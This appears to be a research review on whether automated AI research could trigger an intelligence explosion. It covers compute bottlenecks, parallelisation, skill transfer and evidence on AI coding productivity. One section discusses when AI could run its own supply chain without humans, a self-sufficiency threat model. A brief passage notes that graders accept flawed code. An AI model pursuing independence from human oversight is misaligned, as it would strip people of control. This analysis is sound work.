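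Forethought calculates how much an unlimited supply of superb AI researchers could speed up progress with today's chips, assuming that thinking and compute each account for half of research effort. The first column of speeds below uses this assumption. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of training leading models, so compute's share may be larger. The last column applies the same formula with compute at two thirds.

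| σ between thinking and compute | Maximum speed-up if compute is half of research effort | Maximum speed-up if compute is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 58 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Forethought finds a limit below ten implausible. Brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn from smaller runs and improve every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities, so estimates from manufacturing probably make AI research look more constrained than it is. Those estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding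 workers rather than making them smarter. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.

Forethought concludes that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. It bases this mostly on its judgement about the maximum speed, a judgement that depends on compute's share. If compute's share is two thirds, a σ of 0.83 allows a speed-up of only about eight times, which Forethought would presumably also find too low.

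Forethought also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as software becomes more efficient. One objection is that the largest models also grow, so the number of experiments near their size doesn't increase. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. But researchers may have made up for the shortage by getting better at learning from small runs, and nobody knows how much more they can improve at this. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed.

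Even a σ of 1 would weaken the feedback loop. Research speed would have no upper limit, but with fixed chips, only the share of research effort that comes from thinking would grow. Epoch AI puts compute's share at about two thirds, so the returns to research, r, would fall to a third of their usual value. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the 1 required for progress to keep accelerating. This is a more serious objection to an intelligence explosion than the manufacturing estimates, because it applies even without a strict bottleneck.

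Forethought itself gives only a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion, which it defines as one where under a year of software progress is worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. If σ is in the range Forethought prefers, it expects the shortage of chips to matter little until the amount of thinking has also grown about 100,000-fold.

Epoch AI wants experiments to settle whether AI research has its own bottlenecks. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and compare what they discover, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second test would require one of the largest runs, and few organisations have enough chips for that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI researchers instead of people in such experiments. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much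 more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### When people still do part of the research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the weakest-link model to AI research that people still partly do, whereas the debate about chips usually starts from fully automated research. In the model, research consists of many tasks with σ below 1, and the number of chips and human researchers is fixed. Better AI helps by being more efficient, so each chip does more work on the automated tasks, and more capable, so fewer tasks need a person.

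Progress keeps accelerating only if both happen fast enough:

e/g > 1 and d/((1−σ)g) > 1

Here e is the growth rate of AI's efficiency, d is the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, and g is the growth rate of research effort, all measured over a past period. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research can't proceed until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the total amount of work hardly grows. The second condition resembles the one Davidson and colleagues derived for the whole economy, but applies to tasks within AI research.

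Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The first ratio is therefore 1.07, just above the threshold, and the second is 3.45. With σ at 0.61, the share of tasks that only people can do has to fall by a little under 30% a year, and Tadepalli's figures imply that better software alone reduces it by almost 70%.

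The figure of 70% comes from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to that length and none beyond it. On that assumption, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The assumption is probably too generous, because research tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

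To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. The capability condition held in 85% of them, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the underlying data are too poor.

The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, and the estimates differ by a factor of about ten. One reason is that many improvements work best in very large training runs. In one study that Tadepalli uses, algorithms became about 7,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, future improvements might therefore help much less. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each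 year, and that they might find other methods if they had to.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort and estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, effort has grown faster than staff numbers, and Tadepalli's first ratio falls from 1.07 to about 0.85. Even the capable and efficient AI in Tadepalli's model might then fail to set off an explosion.

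Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop without measuring each bottleneck separately. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI after a rise of 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate, but the gain per point seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

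### Twice the researchers, less than twice the progress

Most models of automated research assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. A second, identical factory can double total output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

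Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding engineers, however many, won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, installing and testing, and each round depends on the one before. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

AI research has similar delays. Each step of a training run depends on the previous one, so adding chips lets a lab do more runs at once but doesn't necessarily shorten any of them. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a lab needed a complete run to learn whether an idea worked, it could complete about four rounds of experiments a year, even with a million AI researchers. But developers can keep improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training shortens the wait. Better judgement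 also reduces the number of rounds. The taste scores in Jaffe and Sherburn measure this saving, since a model with twice the score reaches the same result in half the time on the same chip.

Researchers also have to coordinate. AI systems can share code and results immediately and need no years of training, so Trammell thinks that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time improvement. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied in their thinking than people are.

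The pace of progress after full automation depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they lag behind the workforce but still improve faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

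This weakens the usual argument from past data. With a fixed stock of chips, the feedback loop still fades out if r is below 1. But an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, because the data come from a time when labs usually lacked researchers rather than ways to use them. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but doubts that past growth rates can show when it will happen.

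Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then measure how much that limit rises with better coordination tools, without needing as many chips as the largest training runs require.

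## Would AI that excels at AI research soon excel at everything else?

Even if automated AI research gets past its own bottlenecks, the economy will change only once the resulting systems can do other work, such as nursing or running a chip factory. In a post at Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a reason to expect this soon: the systems produced by automated research would probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than AI needs today. Those skills would include controlling robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips. After that, automating the production of AI would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. On this argument, the automated researchers could know nothing about nursing, as long as they invent a better way of learning that other systems can use to learn it.

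The AI researcher Daniel Paleka makes a similar forecast for a different reason in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). Paleka argues that AI companies concentrate on automating their own research and take each easy gain as soon as it appears, so progress there is fairly steady. They neglect most other intellectual work until that research is automated, and can then automate the rest quickly. A teacher or a novelist would therefore experience a more sudden change than an AI researcher. Paleka expects that for a year or two, public models will do much worse at that other work than they could if companies tried to improve them at it.

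Paleka's forecast assumes that companies can train AI for other work once they turn to it. It doesn't require skill at research to carry over to that work by itself. Between 2019 and 2023, training on more internet text made models better at almost everything, but Paleka doubts that this will happen again on the same scale, because the abilities models still lack are more specialised and have less in common.

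### No skill without practice

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI research inside a data centre can't produce AI that excels at everything, because getting good at a job takes practice on real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects that an isolated AI would keep raising its test scores without getting better at the work.

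The argument starts from the empirical claim that AI gets good at whatever it has the chance to practise. Reed's evidence is the uneven abilities of current systems and the way companies improve them. Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, has described an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if training on one task helped much with others, companies would have shown it by now.

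Reed also claims that AI companies lack the data AI would need to practise most jobs. This claim is empirical too, and Reed admits it is partly a guess. The internet is full of writing about work but has few records of people doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. GitHub, where programmers share their code, has no equivalent for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. Learning a thousand times more from each example would not help an AI where there are no examples.

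Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't fill the gap. The practical reason is that an AI with no access to a real job can't tell whether practising a simulated version is making it better at the real one. Even in coding, Reed notes, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. The second reason is theoretical, and Reed calls it more speculative. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose, and that no simulator, however intelligent, could produce this information before they choose, because it doesn't exist yet.

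Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their systems widely, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves, before AI can excel at most work. But the theoretical reason applies to only some of this work, such as launching a product or winning an election. Whether a weld holds depends on physics, so an AI could practise welding without a market, though it might need real metal. For much physical work, then, Reed's case depends on the empirical claims.

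### What carries over from one skill to another

Researchers have tested the claim about practice by training models on one kind of task and testing them on another. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task used in the training and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. To isolate the cause, they also trained three copies of one small model, one on maths, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. Gains in maths and code carried over to each other, but not to legal, financial or medical questions. All of these models were small by current standards.

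Prior knowledge may explain part of the pattern. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields helped with maths, code and science, but did little for logic, simulation and tables of data. Its explanation is that models have already been trained on a lot of text about maths, code and science, and later training draws that knowledge out. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse, so transfer can be negative even between technical subjects.

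More recent experiments, which train models to work through long tasks with tools, give more support to the critical-capability view. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on maths, general reasoning and other tasks requiring tools. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, found transfer in the opposite direction. After a model was trained on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and similar tools, but no software engineering, its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding test, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also ran a formal test of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. These results come from a single training run in which the model first imitated another model's successful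 attempts, so it's unclear how much the model's own practice contributed.

In a later experiment at the same company, described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a larger model on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside tests. On one that requires building complete software systems, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1 before training. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned "a way of finishing work". Before training, half of its failed attempts on one test had already passed at least 86% of the checks for the requested feature.

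Habits such as checking one's work therefore seem to carry over, and they could help a lot in office jobs where models already have some of the relevant knowledge. Knowledge of a particular field carries over much less, and nothing in these experiments suggests that training a model on code would teach it to calm a confused patient.

Some evidence also goes against Reed's doubts about simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands and also got better at predicting the behaviour of software projects, search tools and other programs. Its score on search rose from 20 to 32 out of 100. This result may not extend to simulating customers or patients, because they don't follow written rules as software does.

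### A better way of learning

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that trained models transfer badly but argues that this matters less than it seems, because the methods used to train them can transfer better. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

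Automated researchers would look for a method that learns from as few examples as people need. They could develop it on coding and maths, test it on something very different, such as accounting software or the game World of Warcraft, and keep revising it until it worked there too. One promising starting point is a model's ability to learn from material in its prompt without retraining, which already takes far less data than training from scratch. Forethought expects some combination of this, artificial training data and new methods to match how efficiently people learn.

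AI companies would still need records of real work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Many firms would hesitate to hand over data that give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay these firms well, or agree to train an AI that works only for the firm that supplied the data. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepted, the others would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in such industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

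AI would need to learn far more efficiently. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words or parts of words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Dwarkesh Patel calls this a nearly million-fold difference, though at the low end of the range it is about 50,000-fold. Bigger models won't close the gap, because by a standard formula for how models improve with size and data, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as today's. Patel leaves open whether AI that learns so inefficiently can discover how to learn efficiently. Forethought is unsure how much more efficient training from scratch has become.

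In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also argues that the companies' spending on individual skills, such as building financial models in Excel, would be pointless if AI could soon learn on the job. The spending is weak evidence of what the companies expect, because those skills can earn money in the meantime.

Reed argues that developing AI that can learn on the job would require a varied set of real problems, because researchers can't tell a good learning method from a bad one without trying it on them. Evolution had such a set, but an isolated data centre wouldn't. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed considers putting cameras on every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Collecting the recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and researchers would need time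 to learn how to handle a new kind of data. Reed thinks such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, says recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods.

Forethought is more convincing that a learning method can transfer, because people's ability to learn does, but Reed's position is stronger on what the method would need. Someone who learns quickly still takes years to become a surgeon, partly because they have to operate on real patients. AI has the advantage that every copy can use what one copy has learned, but some copy still has to get the experience. Forethought's own plan involves a thousand people in every job wearing cameras, which requires a lot of cooperation from the outside economy. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether gathering this experience takes months or years.

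The transfer experiments can't settle this, because they measure whether a trained model gets better at other tasks. A more useful test would count how many examples a learning method developed on code and maths needs to learn an unrelated job. If that number fell steadily towards what a person needs, Reed's timetable would look too slow.

Forethought also concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, because records of good research judgement are much scarcer than code. When AI invents new techniques, it won't have millions of human-written explanations to learn from, as it did for the old ones. Forethought expects such problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, but probably not to more than double the time it takes.

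### Where the income would come from

Reed expects wide deployment to come first because AI needs the data it provides, and Epoch AI expects it partly because it would be worth more than automating research. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that spending on research and development produced only about 20% of that growth. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points to private research, and Epoch AI adds another 0.2 for public research, based on a study that attributes a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it. About half of the 1.9% came from giving workers more machines and buildings, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning by doing.

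Automating ordinary work adds more to economic output than automating research. By Epoch AI's figures, 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as 1% more research does. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

The 20% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the investment that research encourages. Dividing by labour's share of income, as Davidson and colleagues do in their condition for explosive growth, accounts for this. If that share is 60%, the contribution of research rises from 0.4 to about 0.67 percentage points, or 35% of the total, so most of the growth would still have come from elsewhere.

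This estimate is more relevant to who will earn money from AI than to how fast AI will improve. Suppose automated research leads to a robot that can do an electrician's job. Nearly all the income would come from wiring houses, and Epoch AI would count it as the result of broad automation, even though the robot wouldn't exist without the research. The critical-capability view requires only that AI research determine when every other job becomes automatable, which could be true even if AI research accounts for a small part of AI's economic value.

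Epoch AI separately argues that research jobs require so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of them could already do most other jobs. It lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon automate medical laboratories, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research, which involves no tissue samples or toxic chemicals.

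A company that sells AI for ordinary work may still improve its systems faster than one that keeps them for its own research, because the sales help pay for chips. The company would also collect some of the data that Reed thinks it needs.

### Could AI run its own supply chain?

Cotra claims that AI would soon learn the physical work of producing more AI, which includes making chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots it depends on, and keep expanding them even if every person died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

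Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames their software. Patel's observation that a person can learn to operate almost any robot remotely within hours gives this some support. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because their hands are less sensitive than human hands and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Six years earlier, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well, and the company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Even with a prototype as capable as a person, Lee would expect production of 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

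Much depends on how many robots AI would need. Cotra suggests that manufacturers may be making about 10,000 humanoids a year. If output doubled every year, they would have made a million in under seven years, 10 million in about 10 years and 100 million in about 13, ignoring robots that wear out. Cotra's timetable is therefore plausible if a few million durable robots are enough, but too short if AI needs 100 million, unless production grows faster.

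Lee's other main doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because doing so is profitable, or that AI will be good enough at experimenting to work it out. To train AI on it, companies would need the kind of recordings that Reed expects to take years to collect and use. AI could work it out only if it learned more efficiently, as Forethought expects it to.

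They also disagree about how profitable it would be. Lee points out that replacing a chip factory's staff saves their wages but may not make the factory produce any faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee accepts this but suspects that expert know-how is the bottleneck to building them, since firms have probably automated most of the routine work already. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, adds that the incentive to automate is weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain, such as mines. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work, much as general-purpose language models took over many kinds of writing at once.

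Lee instead expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of a job and people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it, so someone would have to be at each mine and each telephone pole. Lee grants that AI could direct such workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it could manage without them, but thinks this would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

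However, self-sufficiency is a much stricter test than transformation. If machines took over tasks worth 99% of GDP, output would rise about sevenfold even at σ = 0.3, with people still working in the mines. Someone could therefore share Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI and still expect transformative AI decades before it.

Lee would forecast an earlier date if cheap, easily repaired humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, because firms could redesign equipment to suit them. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it cannot run without, which Cotra guesses is now tens of millions.

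## What has followed so far from AI's strength in coding and mathematics?

Developments in 2025 and 2026 provide a partial test of the two views, because AI has taken over most of the coding, a supposedly pivotal kind of work, at the leading AI developers. AI writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

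These shares don't show how much faster the work gets done. If engineers spent as long checking AI's code as they used to spend writing their own, AI could write all of it and nothing would get finished sooner.

### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. When it polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold gain, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

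METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates how much eight times as much code increases research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half. If σ between coding and their other work is 1, a researcher's output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so it becomes about 2.8 times as large.

The answer hardly changes at other plausible values of σ. The gain in a researcher's output is between 2.7 and 2.9 times for any σ from 0.5 to 2, and Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise in code that σ is at least 0.5. If σ were zero, extra code would be useless without a matching amount of thinking and experimenting. Researchers could only double that other work even if coding took no time, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. At σ = 0.5, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, and researchers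 must now spend about 17% of their time on it. A lower σ would require a larger speed-up and a smaller share of time, which Kwa finds implausible.

This reasoning assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may build tools they don't need because it is now easy and fun. Kwa allows for this by lowering the estimate to about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

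Research also needs chips, so a company's overall progress speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which progress grows with researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. On that rule, a 2.5-fold gain in output makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's April 2026 assessment, which Kwa quotes, that the speed-up was "well short of" a lasting doubling. The fourfold gain in the staff poll would imply slightly more than a doubling, so either the staff overestimated their gains or the exponent is too high.

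AI use has grown much faster than any of these figures. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The measures below come from two companies and cover different periods, but the gains are smaller on measures closer to actual progress.

| What the figure measures | Increase |
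|---|---|
| AI output generated by the median OpenAI researcher | over 50 times |
| Code per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Output of Anthropic's researchers, by their own estimate | about 4 times |
| Output of Anthropic's researchers, by Kwa's estimate | about 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's overall research progress, implied by Kwa's estimate | about 1.7 times |

Spending suggests that the companies find the extra use worthwhile. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest daily bills at $23,000. But OpenAI presumably spends much less to run its own models than it charges customers.

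AI systems have also been improving faster. By METR's measurements, the length of task they can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023, compared with every seven months before. AI-written code can't have started this acceleration, because AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code in 2023. AI developers have also had more chips each year, so it is hard to say how much AI's own work has contributed since.

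### Measured gains outside the AI companies

Controlled studies find smaller gains. In METR's first experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

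The ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks both results probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours alone and two hours with AI. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

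Chen and Stratton (2026) avoid that problem in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by observing whole firms. Using records of coding, reviews and meetings at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, they compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or never. Coding agents, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of changes submitted for review by 23%. But the firms didn't complete significantly more software tasks or projects, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

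Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. This is direct evidence of a bottleneck, though not necessarily a severe one. By Kwa's simplest formula, 30% more code would raise output by 14% if coding were half of the work, and by 9% if it were a third. The second figure is consistent with the data. The study also averages over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use the tools.

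The newest models still produce a lot of code that needs careful review. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's change. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison, so someone still has to work out which changes to accept. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people can't keep up with the code, but it has also begun to automate review. In a retrospective test, its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

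### Which parts of AI research AI can do

Coding is only one part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks that the work involves. O\*NET is the database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human help. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person directs it closely and puts the parts together.

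The ratings are subjective, but OpenAI has used the same list to sort what its researchers ask agents to do. In January 2026, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of task on the list, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

OpenAI has since estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That estimate is for October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The table combines these reports with Anthropic's, using Epoch AI's six categories.

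| Part of the work | Evidence on what AI can do |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and agents do very little high-level planning |
| Designing experiments | Anthropic's agents designed every experiment in one safety project, but people chose the problem and the scoring |
| Building code and datasets | AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, but agents at OpenAI succeed unaided at only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code for running finished models |
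| Running training and tests | Agents at OpenAI succeed unaided at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs |
| Analysing results | Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone off course |
| Communicating | OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often |

Even coding is therefore only partly automated, if automation means that AI can do the work without help. The strongest results come from work with a clear goal. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

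In the safety project, the agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, their solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

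Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why a clear goal matters so much. An AI can write tests for its own program, run them, fix whatever fails and start again, so it can keep going despite its mistakes. Companies can also train AI more easily on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that AI could complete about half of the easy-to-check software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. For 90% reliability, the tasks had to be much shorter.

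Redwood Research also tested AI on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. On a difficult problem in AI research, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

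Little AI research is as easy to check as those software projects. Most of it requires either expensive experiments or good judgement. Redwood Research therefore expects that if AI excels only at easily checked software, it will speed up research moderately until something else limits progress. It still raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because AI had improved faster than it expected.

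Judgement may improve too. In the test of next steps, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its best model in April 2026. But Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, and used another copy of Claude as the judge. The result is therefore stronger evidence of improvement between models than of how they compare with people.

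Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it lacks good judgement, because most progress comes from trying something at a larger scale, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but AI has been doing more and more of that work, and the company still reports no dramatic acceleration. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was well below the level of its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

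### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics has quick, easy checks that most AI research lacks. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formally written proof, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas without a person judging each one. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. AI has also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

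Testing takes much longer in drug development than in software. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. AI has transformed the design stage for drugs by screening billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In software, testing also happens on a computer, so AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without waiting for physical experiments.

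Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages of research together and concludes that a bottleneck at any stage limits the whole. But under multiplication, making design ten times as productive makes research as a whole ten times as productive, however slow testing is. Adding up the time each stage takes reflects the delay better. If a drug takes five years to discover and ten to test, instant discovery would only cut the total from fifteen years to ten.

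The number of new drugs could still rise by more than that. If the molecules AI found were twice as likely to pass their trials, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. The trials would then limit how soon patients benefit from AI's discoveries more than how much they benefit.

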